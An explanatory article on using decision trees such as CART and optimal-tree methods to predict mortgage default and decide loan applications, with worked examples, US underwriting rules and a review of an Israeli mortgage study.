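# Decision Trees for Predicting Mortgage Default and Deciding Loan Applications

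## How is a mortgage application decided, and where does a default tree fit in?

A mortgage is a loan for buying or refinancing a home, with the home as security. Before granting one, a lender tries to judge how likely the applicant is to stop paying, and a decision tree is one tool for doing so. The tree sorts past borrowers into groups by a short sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their credit score was below 660, and records the share of each group that failed to repay. A new applicant's answers place them in one of these groups, and the lender refuses the loan if that group's share is above a limit.

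For most applicants in the United States, the process instead involves large statistical models, fixed eligibility rules and human underwriters (the staff who assess a loan's risk). Default trees are used mostly in research.

### Default and the cost of a mistake

Default is a serious failure to repay, and each study has to choose its own threshold. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) counts a loan as a default if the borrower falls three or more payments (90 days) behind at any time in the first 24 months. By that measure, 2.9% of the study's 39.3 million US loans, made between 2004 and 2021, defaulted. The period includes the 2008 housing crash, so a lender in a calm year would probably see a lower rate. The measure also misses borrowers who pay for four years and then stop.

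Because default is rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of a model. Predicting repayment for every one of those loans would have been right 97 times in 100 but useless to a lender. Sensitivity, the share of eventual defaulters that a model flags, and specificity, the share of good borrowers that it passes, are more informative.

A wrong approval is a loan to someone who later defaults. Whoever holds the loan loses the unpaid balance, less what the house sells for, plus the missed interest and the legal expense of foreclosure. The borrower loses the home and has a damaged credit record for years. A false denial turns away an applicant who would have repaid. The lender forgoes the interest and fees, and the applicant misses out on the house or pays more for credit elsewhere. A wrong approval usually costs the lender far more per loan, but good borrowers outnumber defaulters by more than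 thirty to one, so a careless rule can produce many false denials.

Lenders also see only one of these mistakes. They find out when a loan they approved goes bad, but not whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this missing information selective labels, and it affects every model trained on past loans, including trees.

### The numbers on an application

Three measurements are common in mortgage lending. One is the credit score, which summarizes a person's borrowing record at the credit bureaus as a single number, usually between 300 and 850 in the United States. A higher score indicates a safer borrower. Among the loans from 2018 onwards that Elzayn and colleagues tracked, the median score was 747.

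The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the value of the home. A buyer who puts down $30,000 on a $300,000 house borrows $270,000 and has a ratio of 90%. The other 10% is the buyer's stake. It protects the lender because the house can lose that much value before a sale no longer covers the debt, ignoring selling costs.

The debt-to-income ratio is monthly debt payments as a share of monthly income. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025), the debts include the payment on the new mortgage, credit card payments, leases, and instalment debts with more than ten months left. Instalment debts with less time left count only if they significantly affect the borrower's ability to pay. Fannie Mae is a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, so its definitions also affect how other lenders assess applications.

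### One applicant, one tree

Suppose a lender grows a small decision tree from the records of 10,000 past loans (all numbers in this example are invented). The tree first splits borrowers by whether their credit score was below 660. It then splits those below 660 by whether their loan-to-value ratio was above 90%, and the rest by whether their debt-to-income ratio was above 45%. This puts each borrower into one of four final groups, called leaves.

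| Leaf | Credit score | Next question | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 660 | loan-to-value above 90% | 600 | 72 | 12% |
| B | below 660 | loan-to-value 90% or less | 1,400 | 70 | 5% |
| C | 660 or more | debt-to-income above 45% | 1,500 | 60 | 4% |
| D | 660 or more | debt-to-income 45% or less | 6,500 | 91 | 1.4% |

An applicant with a credit score of 640 wants to borrow $282,000 against a $300,000 house. Her score is below 660, so she goes down the low-score branch. Her loan-to-value ratio is 94%, which puts her in leaf A, where 12% of past borrowers defaulted. A lender that denies applications with a predicted default rate above 10% would refuse her.

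Her debt-to-income ratio is a comfortable 40%, but it didn't affect the decision because the tree checks it on a branch she never reached. A down payment $12,000 larger would have brought her loan-to-value ratio to exactly 90% and moved her to leaf B, where the default rate is 5% and applications are approved. The main attraction of a tree is that anyone can check this reasoning by hand.

In this example, refusing everyone in leaf A would have avoided 72 of the 293 defaults, a sensitivity of about 25%. It would also have turned away 528 people who repaid, a little over seven for each defaulter. Specificity would still be about 95%, because the lender would have approved most of the 9,707 borrowers who repaid. The 12% default rate is an average for the leaf, so it applies both to someone with a score of 655 and a loan-to-value ratio of 91% and to someone at 540 and 97%, though few lenders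 would consider them equally risky.

### Trees of defaults and trees of denials

The same procedure works on any yes-or-no outcome, and people often confuse trees built on different outcomes. In a tree built from records of who defaulted, a leaf with 12% means that 12% of those borrowers failed to repay, so the tree estimates the risk of default. If the tree is built from records of whom lenders turned down, 12% means that lenders refused 12% of those applicants. That tree describes how lenders have behaved, whether or not they had good reason.

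With American data, a denial tree is much easier to build than a default tree. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), lenders report nearly every application and its outcome, which gave Elzayn and colleagues 211.8 million approved or denied applications from 2004 to 2023. These records don't cover repayment, so to learn who defaulted, the researchers had to match the approved loans to a separate database from the companies that collect the payments. A default tree therefore leaves out applicants who didn't get a loan, whom a denial tree can include.

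If lenders have long refused everyone with a score below 620, a denial tree will probably split at 620 and show a denial rate of 100% below it. A default tree will have no loans below 620 to learn from. Someone who read the denial tree as a risk model would mistake the lenders' rule for proof that the rule was right. Denial trees are suited to other questions, such as whether race affected lenders' decisions in a well-known set of Boston applications.

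### What decides mortgages in practice

In the United States the lender decides, but it often plans to sell the loan or needs insurance on it, and the buyer or insurer sets conditions. Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) lets lenders either have an underwriter assess the application by hand or submit it to Desktop Underwriter (DU), Fannie Mae's automated system, which estimates the probability of serious delinquency and returns a recommendation. Fannie Mae also uses DU as its standard for assessing the risk of manually underwritten loans. Freddie Mac, the other large government-sponsored buyer, has its own system, Loan Product Advisor.

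DU uses many more inputs than a small tree could. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists the borrower's credit history, late payments, use of revolving credit, past foreclosures and recent credit inquiries. It also lists the loan-to-value ratio, cash reserves, debt-to-income ratio, loan term, property type and whether the borrower will live in the property, among others. The list shows whether each factor raises or lowers risk but gives no weights, so an applicant cannot reproduce the calculation.

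In DU, a low loan-to-value ratio or large reserves may also offset a weakness elsewhere in the application. In the invented tree, savings could not have helped the applicant in leaf A, because none of the questions concerned savings. But DU does resemble a tree in how it treats the debt-to-income ratio. According to Fannie Mae, a high ratio hurts most when other high-risk factors are present, and a tree represents that kind of dependence between features by putting different questions on different branches.

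An unfavourable result from DU is not necessarily a refusal. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) describes a Refer with Caution result as a level of risk that the company does not accept for DU loans. The lender can still consider manual underwriting or another loan programme, or turn the applicant down. In its notes for DU version 12.0, Fannie Mae (2024) planned to update the model up to four times a year from 2025, compared with once or twice in the past, so a printed tree would go out of date fairly quickly.

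The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against losses on loans to borrowers who often have lower credit scores or small down payments. Lenders use FHA's own model, the TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard, through automated underwriting systems. According to an FHA notice carried by RealEstateRama, most FHA loans at the time went through TOTAL. If the system refers an application instead of accepting it, FHA requires an underwriter to assess the whole file, according to its user guide.

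An ordinary scorecard adds points for each feature of an applicant and compares the total with a limit. Lenders usually set the points by logistic regression, a statistical method that fits one weight to each feature. Every feature counts for every applicant, and a good value on one can make up for a bad value on another. A tree instead reaches its result from the answers to two or three questions, without using the rest of the application.

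### Fixed cut-offs that work like short trees

Mortgage decisions also use simple cut-off rules, which are trees with a single split. The most familiar in American mortgage lending was a minimum credit score of 620. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed that minimum for DU loan files created on or after 16 November 2025. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025).

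Fannie Mae's *DU Version 12.0 November Update* (2025) replaced the credit score threshold with a minimum credit risk standard that DU computes from the credit report itself. This is closer to refusing applicants in a leaf with a high default rate, because the cut-off now applies to estimated risk instead of a single feature used as a proxy for it.

Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026), dated 4 November 2026, still requires a minimum credit score of 620 for fixed-rate loans that a person underwrites and 640 for adjustable-rate ones, with a few exceptions. Loans with federal insurance or guarantees need at least 620 if the lender wants to sell them to Fannie Mae. Scores also affect the fees on a loan. Individual lenders can set their own minimums too, and HUD (2013) complained of such extra requirements, which the industry calls overlays, on FHA loans.

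The other well-known number is a debt-to-income ratio of 43%. Federal rules require lenders to make a reasonable effort to determine that a borrower can repay. A loan that meets the definition of a "qualified mortgage" gives the lender some protection from liability under those rules. The general version of that definition required a ratio of no more than 43% (Federal Register, 2020). Lenders could still make loans above that limit, but without that version's protection, so they had a strong reason not to exceed it.

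The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules, replaced the 43% limit in December 2020 with a test of the loan's price (NAHB, *CFPB Issues Final Qualified Mortgage Rules*, 2020). The new test compares the loan's annual percentage rate with the average rate that well-qualified borrowers get. It was in force this year, since the bureau adjusted the price thresholds for 2026 (Orrick, 2025). The test may change again, because the qualified-mortgage definition was among the rules under review as of July (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB releases 2026 regulatory agenda detailing planned rulemakings*, 2026).

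Fannie Mae still sets hard limits on debt ratios. The maximum is 50% for loans underwritten through Desktop Underwriter (DU) and 36% for manually underwritten loans, or up to 45% if the borrower has a sufficient credit score and reserves. The manual rule is a small decision tree that checks the debt ratio first and then, if it is between 36% and 45%, the borrower's credit score and reserves.

FHA once had a rule with an even simpler tree structure. From April 2013, HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* (2013) required lenders to send any loan with both a credit score below 620 and a debt-to-income ratio above 43% to a human underwriter. If the TOTAL scorecard accepted such a loan, the lender had to override the acceptance. The rule is a tree with two splits that sends loans meeting both conditions to manual underwriting instead of refusing them.

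The result of that closer look depended on a further cut-off. In its revised standards for manual underwriting, which followed later in 2013, HUD barred borrowers with scores below 580 from exceeding the standard ratios of 31% for housing costs and 43% for all debts. Under the letter, a person would have to review an application from a borrower with a score of 570 and a debt ratio of 46%, but under the manual standards that person could not approve it. Under a 2010 letter, HUD did not allow FHA financing for borrowers with scores below 500. FHA has since rewritten its handbook, so these documents describe the practice of those years.

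These rules resemble a fitted default tree, but officials chose the cut-offs as policy, and the rules give no default rate for the people on either side of them. A fitted tree's cut-offs come from loan records, and each leaf has a default rate, so a lender can at least see what a refusal is based on.

### From research to refusal

The Fannie Mae and FHA rules describe no lender that uses a single default tree to refuse mortgages. This is weak evidence that none exists, since lenders rarely publish their internal credit policies, and a small lender that keeps its own loans could use a tree without outsiders knowing.

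The research literature mostly proposes using default trees to decide loan applications. *Modifying Final Splits of Classification Tree for Fine-tuning Subpopulation Target* (Wang, Jiao and Wang, 2025) includes mortgage lending in a survey titled "Extensive use of CART for policy targeting" (CART is the standard method for growing trees), but the survey gives little evidence of extensive use in mortgage lending. It cites three studies that predict default rates for groups of borrowers on mortgages and other loans, including Feldman and Gross's study of Israeli mortgages. It adds that lenders "can use the result to determine whether to deny a loan request", but names no lender that does. It rightly lists studies of race and loan denials separately.

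The idea of sorting people this way is much older than automated underwriting. In 1963 James Morgan and John Sonquist, at the University of Michigan, proposed analysing surveys by repeatedly splitting the respondents into pairs of groups whose outcomes differed as much as possible. In 1984 Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published CART, which gave a systematic way to grow a large tree and then cut it back.

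By 1995 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO was trying trees on its own loans. *Data Mining for loan evaluation at ABN AMRO*, by Feelders, le Loux and van 't Zand, studied 52,569 of its personal loans, of which 1,039, about 2%, had fallen 60 days or more into arrears. The bank already used a scorecard, with points for things like age, home ownership, years with an employer and past arrears, and it refused applicants whose total was too low. The researchers compared a tree, grown with a program called C4.5, with linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that uses one weighted sum to separate good borrowers from bad.

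Because there were so few defaulters, the researchers feared that a program learning from the raw records would do badly, so they trained both methods on 700 defaulters and 1,000 good borrowers. They then tested them on 339 defaulters and 450 good borrowers. The tree classified 73.6% of the test cases correctly and the discriminant analysis 71.4%. If the methods were equally good, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in seven, so the result does not settle which is more accurate. The tree needed only 10 of the 38 available features, while the discriminant analysis needed 17, and the researchers preferred the tree because it was easier to understand and adapt.

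Defaulters made up 43% of the test cases but 2% of the bank's loans, so the 73.6% figure does not apply directly to everyday lending. For the same reason, a leaf where half the training cases are defaulters does not describe a group in which half the borrowers default. Anyone comparing a leaf with a denial threshold has to undo the rebalancing of the training data first.

The first split in the tree was on the type of credit, and several types led directly to a leaf of non-defaulters. All of them were mortgage credit, where the home gives the bank a strong guarantee of payment.

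Feelders and colleagues wrote that their tree "should definitely not be used" on people applying for a loan at the bank. The bank's scorecard rejected almost everyone with certain recorded arrears, so the data included hardly any such people and the tree did not use that feature. Used alone on new applicants, the tree would not have accounted for one of the bank's strongest warning signs. It could serve only as an extra filter after the scorecard, which would always reduce the number of loans. A lender that added its own default tree after DU would be in the same position. The researchers also noted that many credit studies with better results had predicted an expert's decision to accept or reject, which is easier than predicting default among people the bank had already approved. They concluded that the bank would have to collect data on the loans its scorecard rejected to make further progress.

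## How is a tree grown from loan records?

CART builds a tree in two stages. It first splits the loans repeatedly until the tree is much too large, then cuts the tree back to the size that predicts best on loans that were not used to grow it. The procedure is still standard four decades after the 1984 book. Therneau and Atkinson (2026), in *Recursive Partitioning and Regression Trees*, describe their free package rpart, last updated in March, as an implementation of most of that book.

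Feldman and Gross (2003), in *Mortgage Default*, applied CART to 3,035 Israeli mortgages and explained its steps to real-estate researchers. The steps are easier to follow on an invented sample of 1,000 loans, of which 50 defaulted.

### Finding the best question

All 1,000 loans start in one group. CART tries every yes-or-no question that the records allow and keeps the one that best separates defaulters from the rest.

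For a numeric feature such as the credit score, each question compares the value with a cut-off. The algorithm needs to try only the midpoints between neighbouring values in the data, because moving a cut-off within a gap doesn't change which loans fall on each side. If the sample contains 150 different credit scores, there are 149 possible splits on the score. Only the order of the values matters, so replacing income with its logarithm leaves the tree unchanged, and one borrower with an extremely high income has hardly any effect.

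A question about a categorical feature divides its categories into two sets, and L categories can be divided in 2^(L−1) − 1 ways. Feldman and Gross recorded the borrower's occupation in 19 categories, which gives 262,143 possible splits from that feature alone. With so many candidates, a few will look good by luck, which is one reason for cutting the tree back later.

To compare candidate splits, CART measures how mixed each group is, usually with the Gini measure, p(1−p), where p is the group's default rate. It is zero when everyone in the group repaid or everyone defaulted, and it peaks at 0.25 when half defaulted. The whole sample has a 5% default rate, so its Gini measure is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Some software doubles the figure, which doesn't change the ranking of the splits.

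The gain from a split is the parent group's Gini measure minus the average for the two new groups, weighted by their share of the loans:

gain = I(parent) − share(left) × I(left) − share(right) × I(right)

Splitting on a low credit score puts 200 loans with 30 defaults on one side and 800 loans with 20 defaults on the other. The default rates are 15% and 2.5%, and the Gini measures are 0.1275 and 0.0244. Their weighted average is 0.2 × 0.1275 + 0.8 × 0.0244 = 0.0450. The Gini measure before the split was 0.0475, so the gain is 0.0475 − 0.0450 = 0.0025.

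Splitting on a high loan-to-value ratio gives 300 loans with 27 defaults (9%) and 700 with 23 (3.3%). The weighted average impurity is 0.0468, a gain of only about 0.0007, so the tree uses the score split instead.

The gain simplifies to the product of the two shares and the squared difference between the two default rates. For the score split, that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.125², or 0.0025 again. A good split therefore needs a wide difference in default rates and two reasonably large groups.

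### Why CART does not simply count errors

A more obvious method would label each group by its majority and choose the split that leaves the fewest wrong labels. It fails on these loans because no group reaches a 50% default rate. Even the low-score group is 85% good borrowers, so majority labelling would approve everyone. It would make 50 errors before the score split, 50 after it, and 50 after the loan-to-value split, so neither split would count as an improvement.

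Therneau and Atkinson (2019), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, give a similar case in which 80% of a sample belongs to one class. A split produces one group that is 54% that class and another that is 100%. The split is very informative, but the error count doesn't change because both groups have the same majority class. They note that with such a large majority, the first few splits often fail to reduce the error count. The Gini measure avoids this problem because it is a curved function of the default rate, so any split into groups with different default rates has a positive gain.

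The useful output of a default tree is the default rate in each leaf, because a lender's threshold for denying a loan is usually far below 50% and depends on the costs of approving a loan that defaults and denying one that would have been repaid.

### Splitting again

CART then repeats the search over all the questions within each new group. Suppose 80 of the 200 low-score loans also have a high loan-to-value ratio, and 18 of those 80 (22.5%) defaulted, compared with 12 of the other 120 (10%). Among the 800 loans with better scores, the same question separates 220 loans with 9 defaults (4.1%) from 580 loans with 11 defaults (1.9%).

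Measured over all 1,000 loans, the loan-to-value question is about ten times as useful on the low-score branch as on the high-score branch. CART might therefore split the low-score branch on loan-to-value and the high-score branch on something else, perhaps the debt-to-income ratio. Someone building a scorecard would have to add a special term for the combination of score and loan-to-value.

Splitting continues until every group is pure, no question has a positive gain, or the groups reach a minimum size. The resulting tree fits the past loans too closely. A leaf that holds a single defaulted loan has a default rate of 100%, which is a poor estimate of the next applicant's risk.

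### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far, the procedure has given equal weight to approving a borrower who defaults and denying one who would have repaid. Suppose instead that the first error costs the lender ten times as much as the second (again an invented figure).

When there are only two outcomes, putting the costs directly into the Gini formula does not change the ranking of the splits, because it multiplies every gain by the sum of the two costs. Therneau and Atkinson conclude that this version in effect ignores the costs, and their software leaves it out. Feldman and Gross list the same formula among CART's options.

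Counting each default as ten loans, a method called altered priors, does work. The 50 defaults then count as 500 loans, against 950 good ones. In the low-score group, 300 weighted defaults outnumber 170 good borrowers, so the majority label changes from approve to refuse. The choice of split can change too. The table adds a third question, whether the borrower has had a recent foreclosure.

| Question | Loans and defaults if yes | Loans and defaults if no | Plain gain | Gain with each default counted ten times |
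|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 200, 30 | 800, 20 | 0.0025 | 0.041 |
| High loan-to-value ratio | 300, 27 | 700, 23 | 0.0007 | 0.014 |
| Recent foreclosure | 20, 9 | 980, 41 | 0.0033 | 0.022 |

Without extra weight on defaults, the foreclosure question would come first because it isolates a tiny group with a 45% default rate. With the extra weight, the score question comes first because it catches 30 of the 50 defaulters instead of 9. In rpart, the weights affect only the choice of split, and the program then evaluates each leaf using the actual costs and proportions.

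The guide to scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, warns that trees are biased when one class dominates and recommends giving both classes the same total weight. With 50 defaults in 1,000 loans, each default would count 19 times as much as a repaid loan. This is a reasonable way to give defaults more influence on the tree, but it affects the splits the same way as assuming that a wrong approval costs 19 times as much as a wrong denial, which a lender may not believe.

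Sampling has the same effect as weighting. A consulting firm built Feldman and Gross's data set from about 1,500 delinquent mortgages and about 1,500 others chosen at random from the bank's files. The leaves of a tree grown from such a sample need the same correction as those of the Dutch bank's tree. When Feldman and Gross set the cost of accepting a bad borrower at 1.5 times the cost of rejecting a good one, the tree became smaller and stopped using the features of the mortgage itself. It identified more of the defaulters but also rejected more of the good borrowers.

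### Cutting the tree back

To decide how much of the oversized tree to keep, CART puts a price on size. It scores each tree T by

R(T) + α|T|

where R(T) is the average cost of the tree's mistakes, |T| is its number of leaves, and α is the price of one more leaf. When α is zero, an extra leaf is free. As α rises, branches that save too little drop off, and at a high enough price only the undivided sample is left.

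With the ten-to-one costs, approving all 1,000 applicants costs 500 units (50 defaulters at 10 each), or 0.50 per loan. After the score split, the lender refuses the low-score group and approves the rest. It loses 170 good borrowers, which costs 170, and takes on 20 defaulters, which costs 200. The total is 370, or 0.37 per loan. The split saves 0.13 per loan and adds one leaf, so pruning keeps the split as long as α is below 0.13.

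Pruning removes the second split, on loan-to-value ratio among the low scorers, for any positive α. At these costs refusing is cheaper in both new leaves, so the split does not reduce R(T) from 0.37. Removing it is sensible if the lender only wants decisions. A lender that also uses default rates to set prices would lose the distinction between the leaves' rates of 22.5% and 10%, and would do better to prune by a measure that rewards accurate rates.

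If the two mistakes cost the same, R(T) is 0.05 for every tree in this example, so pruning removes all the splits. Because rpart uses equal costs unless the analyst changes the setting, it may return a tree with no splits when defaults are rare.

CART chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the loans at random into ten parts, grows a tree on nine of them, prunes it at each candidate α, and records the cost of the mistakes on the tenth. It repeats this with each part held out in turn and adds up the costs for each α. It then prunes the tree grown from all the loans, using the α with the lowest total cost. A lender with plenty of data can set aside a single test sample instead, which is quicker. With only 50 defaults, each of the ten parts contains about five, so the cost estimates are rough.

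The estimated cost usually drops steeply over the first few leaves, stays nearly flat for a while and then rises slowly. Where the minimum falls on the flat stretch is mostly chance. Under the one-standard-error rule, CART takes the smallest tree whose cost is within one standard error of the minimum. If the lowest cost were 0.352 with nine leaves and a standard error of 0.020, CART would instead choose a four-leaf tree with a cost of 0.365. In one of their runs, Feldman and Gross rejected the tree with the lowest estimated cost because, with 36 leaves, it was unwieldy.

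### Loans with missing information

Loan files have gaps, and an ordinary logistic regression has to discard any borrower with even one missing value. CART keeps these borrowers by using surrogate splits. For each question in the tree, it finds the other question that most often sends loans down the same branch, and uses it when the answer to the original question is missing. If an applicant has no credit score, the surrogate might be whether she has missed a rent payment.

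Therneau and Atkinson give a medical example with 146 cancer patients, in which the first split is on tumour grade. The best stand-in is a cut-off on a related measure, the Gleason score, which sends 126 of the 146 patients (86%) the same way as the grade split. Sending everyone to the larger side would match the grade split for 85 patients. The stand-in achieves (126 − 85) / (146 − 85), or about 0.67, of the possible improvement over that baseline. The software keeps a stand-in only if it beats the baseline.

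Stand-in questions handle occasional missing values well, but they can be much weaker than the questions they replace. The printed tree also leaves them out unless the analyst asks for them, so a reader may not see that two applicants at the same branch were sorted by different questions.

### What choosing one split at a time can miss

CART is what programmers call a greedy method. It picks the best first question without checking how well later questions could split the resulting groups, and it never goes back to change its choice.

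Suppose that 1,000 borrowers have either fixed or adjustable interest rates, and that half of each group have incomes that rise and fall with interest rates. The 500 whose loan suits their income default 2% of the time, and the other 500 default 8% of the time. Splitting on loan type alone gives a default rate of 5% on both sides, as does splitting on income type alone, so neither split has any gain. CART would start with some other feature that has a tiny gain, or stop, even though a tree with just these two features would separate the riskier borrowers from the safer ones.

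Exact cancellation like this must be rare in real loan records. Weaker versions, where a feature looks uninformative until the loans have been split on another, are more likely. If a greedy method passes over such a feature at first, a limit of two or three levels leaves it few later splits in which to use it. Without a limit, the method can usually find the pattern, but the tree is larger and harder to read.

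### Searching all the small trees

An optimal-tree method searches all trees up to a given depth for the one with the lowest total of errors plus a penalty per leaf. This score has the same form as CART's R(T) + α|T|, but CART only compares pruned versions of the one tree it grew.

Trying every possible tree one by one is impractical. With 100 yes-or-no features and five levels, the search could involve about 200^5, or 320 billion, subproblems. Once the first question splits the loans by credit score, the best tree for the low-score loans does not depend on how the other loans are split, so the program can solve the two sides separately. The program can also reach the same group of loans by asking questions in a different order, such as low score then high loan-to-value or the reverse, so it can store the answer the first time and reuse it.

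Most of the remaining reduction in the search comes from bounds. The program records the best complete tree found so far and calculates the lowest total penalty that any unfinished tree could have. With the ten-to-one costs and a penalty of 0.02 per leaf, the score tree has a total penalty of 0.37 + 0.04 = 0.41. Suppose the program has shown that, in any tree that begins with the purpose of the loan, home purchases alone would add at least 0.40. The remaining loans need at least one leaf, which adds 0.02, so every such tree has a total of at least 0.42. The program can drop all of these trees without examining the remaining loans and still prove that the final tree is the best one. The proof covers only the training loans and the available questions, so it doesn't directly show that the tree is best for future borrowers.

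*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared optimal trees with CART trees on 109 datasets. With the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by 1.3 percentage points at three levels, 1.6 at four and 1.7 at five. Without a depth limit, CART was as accurate as the five-level optimal trees, but its trees were five times as large. The gap did not close with more data, although some researchers had expected it to. On one large dataset with 10,000 training cases, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with over a hundred.

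In these tests, optimal trees overfit only when the researchers did not tune the tree's size, despite their reputation for overfitting. A gain of one or two points is modest. The stronger argument for using optimal trees in lending is that eight questions and answers fit on a page, unlike a hundred leaves.

### Making the search fast enough

Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, found that greedy splits harm a tree most near the top. Near the leaves, few questions remain and the greedy split is usually close to the best one. Their method, SPLIT, therefore searches every combination of questions for the top levels (two of five in their main tests), assuming that greedy splits will complete the tree. It then fixes the top levels and replaces the greedy splits below them with optimal ones.

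SPLIT was often more than 100 times as fast as its competitors, with almost no loss of accuracy. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, it took about 10 seconds, while a leading optimal method took about 1,000. SPLIT could be slightly slower for very small trees, but those took only about a second. A quicker variant, LicketySPLIT, applies the same idea one level at a time and usually needed about one second. The test data closest to mortgages were about 10,000 records of home-equity credit lines from FICO, the credit-score company. A related program, RESPLIT, collects the many trees that are nearly as good as the best.

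In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) limit the search to 20 promising yes-or-no features at a time. Many borrowers then look identical, so the program merges each identical group into one weighted record. It finds the best tree for this reduced problem, keeps the features that tree uses, and tries new ones alongside them.

At four levels, the new method's median run took 17.84 seconds, against 607.11 for the full search, which often hit its ten-minute limit. Across the comparisons at two to four levels, the two methods' average accuracy on new cases differed by no more than a tenth of a point. At five to seven levels, the full search produced no tree in the time allowed, while the new method always returned one. But the new method's proof of optimality covers only the 20 features under consideration, so it can miss the best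 tree overall.

Two of the five datasets, the FICO home-equity records and the 150,000 records from the Give Me Some Credit contest, were about consumer credit. Accuracy on new cases was best with five levels on the first and three on the second, so there is little reason to use very deep trees, at least for credit data of this kind. When Tu and Fan allowed 20 intervals per numeric feature instead of 100, the median running time of their fixed-feature method fell from about two minutes to seven seconds, and accuracy hardly changed.

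Other programs search the original cut-offs instead of dividing the numbers into ranges in advance. In *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026) compared 18 orders for searching the possible trees. On three-level classification trees, their program was 110 times as fast as an earlier one, Quant-BnB, and about as fast as the best existing competitor. It proved a tree optimal most quickly when it solved small groups of cases first, because these soon gave bounds that eliminated other trees. On deeper trees, nearly every search still reached the 15-minute limit before finishing.

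Stopping many of these search programs early can leave a lopsided tree that is worse than a greedy one, according to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026). Newer programs start from the greedy tree and improve on it, so a lender that stops one early still has a tree at least as good as the greedy one on the training loans.

Most of these tests measured plain accuracy. For the 1,000 invented loans, the most accurate tree is a single leaf that approves everyone, and a faster search would return the same tree. An optimal method can minimise the lender's costs directly, without a substitute such as the Gini measure. Van der Linden and colleagues regard this as a main advantage over greedy growth. Tu and Fan's software includes a cost-sensitive version, but their published timings and accuracy figures come from the version that maximises plain accuracy.

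## What did a tree find in real mortgage defaults?

Real borrowers are harder to classify than the invented ones. Feldman and Gross ran CART on the files of a major Israeli mortgage bank. The more accurate of the two trees they recommended classified about 60% of borrowers correctly, in a sample where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They still thought a bank could apply the rules directly. They printed both trees, so readers can check that opinion.

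Feldman and Gross circulated a draft in March 2003 and a fuller discussion paper in October 2003, then published the journal article in June 2005. The tree figures here come from the October paper, whose table of results matches the March draft. The 2005 article's abstract repeats their conclusions about which features matter but gives no figures for any tree.

### The loans

The bank issued these fixed-rate home loans between 1993 and 1997, and the records show their status at the end of 1998. A loan counted as a default if the borrower had ever been at least 90 days late. The records do not show when a borrower fell behind, how often or by how much, so someone who missed a few months of payments in 1994 and then caught up counts the same as someone who stopped paying for good.

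No one in the sample lost a home. Loans were small relative to property values, borrowers were liable with their other assets and income, and guarantors had co-signed the mortgages. When a borrower fell behind, the bank collected from the guarantors. So "default" here means something milder than in American data.

The 33 features include the loan's size and term, the property's value, and the borrower's income, education, occupation, age and number of children. They also include whether the borrower came from Russia or Ethiopia, though none of the trees used this. The data has no credit history, because the major banks had opposed a national database, and no loan-to-value ratio. Loan size and property value are separate features, and a tree that splits on one feature at a time cannot easily reconstruct their ratio. The study concludes that facts about the borrower predict default better than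 facts about the mortgage, but its comparison leaves out the loan-to-value ratio, one of the strongest mortgage facts that lenders use.

A loan from early 1993 had almost six years to fall 90 days behind, while one from late 1997 had only about one. Feldman and Gross thought this didn't matter, since the bank repossessed nothing and delinquency was therefore "ageless". This is unconvincing because, although guarantors explain why nobody lost a home, recent loans still had less time to become delinquent.

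### Six questions about a borrower

Feldman and Gross grew five trees under different settings. Tree 2 gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake and uses the one-standard-error rule for pruning. It has six questions, and at each one some borrowers get their final rating while the rest go on to the next.

| Question, in order | Answer that settles the rating | Borrowers | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
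| Education | at least some college | 995 | good |
| Loan term | about 28 years or more | 284 | bad |
| Job status | self-employed, student or housewife | 312 | bad |
| Occupation | military, care giver or religious student | 118 | good |
| Children | three or more | 480 | bad |
| Age | 32.6 or younger | 520 | bad |
| Age | over 32.6 | 326 | good |

In Feldman and Gross's tree, a 40-year-old policeman without a college education who wants a 25-year mortgage is a good risk if he has two children but a bad risk if he has three. His income and the size of the loan don't matter. A college graduate is a good risk regardless of job, loan term or number of children. Feldman and Gross singled out this contrast as one of the tree's few surprises.

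The occupation rule is less settled than it looks in the table. In Feldman and Gross's March draft, the same leaf of 118 borrowers included engineers, academics and physicians, alongside military and child-care workers. The October diagram drops engineers, academics and physicians and adds religious students. Perhaps no one on this branch worked in the dropped professions, which would be unsurprising among people without college. Otherwise one of the lists is a mistake, and a bank that wanted to use the rule would have to ask which one is correct.

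The diagrams also omit the number of defaulters in each leaf, which is the figure a lender needs most. They give only the leaf's size and label. "Good" in tree 2 means that fewer than half of the sampled borrowers in the leaf defaulted, which could be 10% or 49%.

### What changed when a missed default cost more

Tree 3, the smaller tree that CART produced at a cost ratio of 1.5 to 1, has only two splits. It classifies the 2,040 borrowers without any college as bad risks. Of the 995 with at least some college, it classifies the 221 managers and senior managers as bad risks and the other 774 as good. A lender following this tree would refuse about three quarters of the sample.

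Counting each defaulter as 1.5 good borrowers lowers the share of defaulters needed to call a leaf bad from 50% to 40%, because four defaulters then count as much as six good borrowers.

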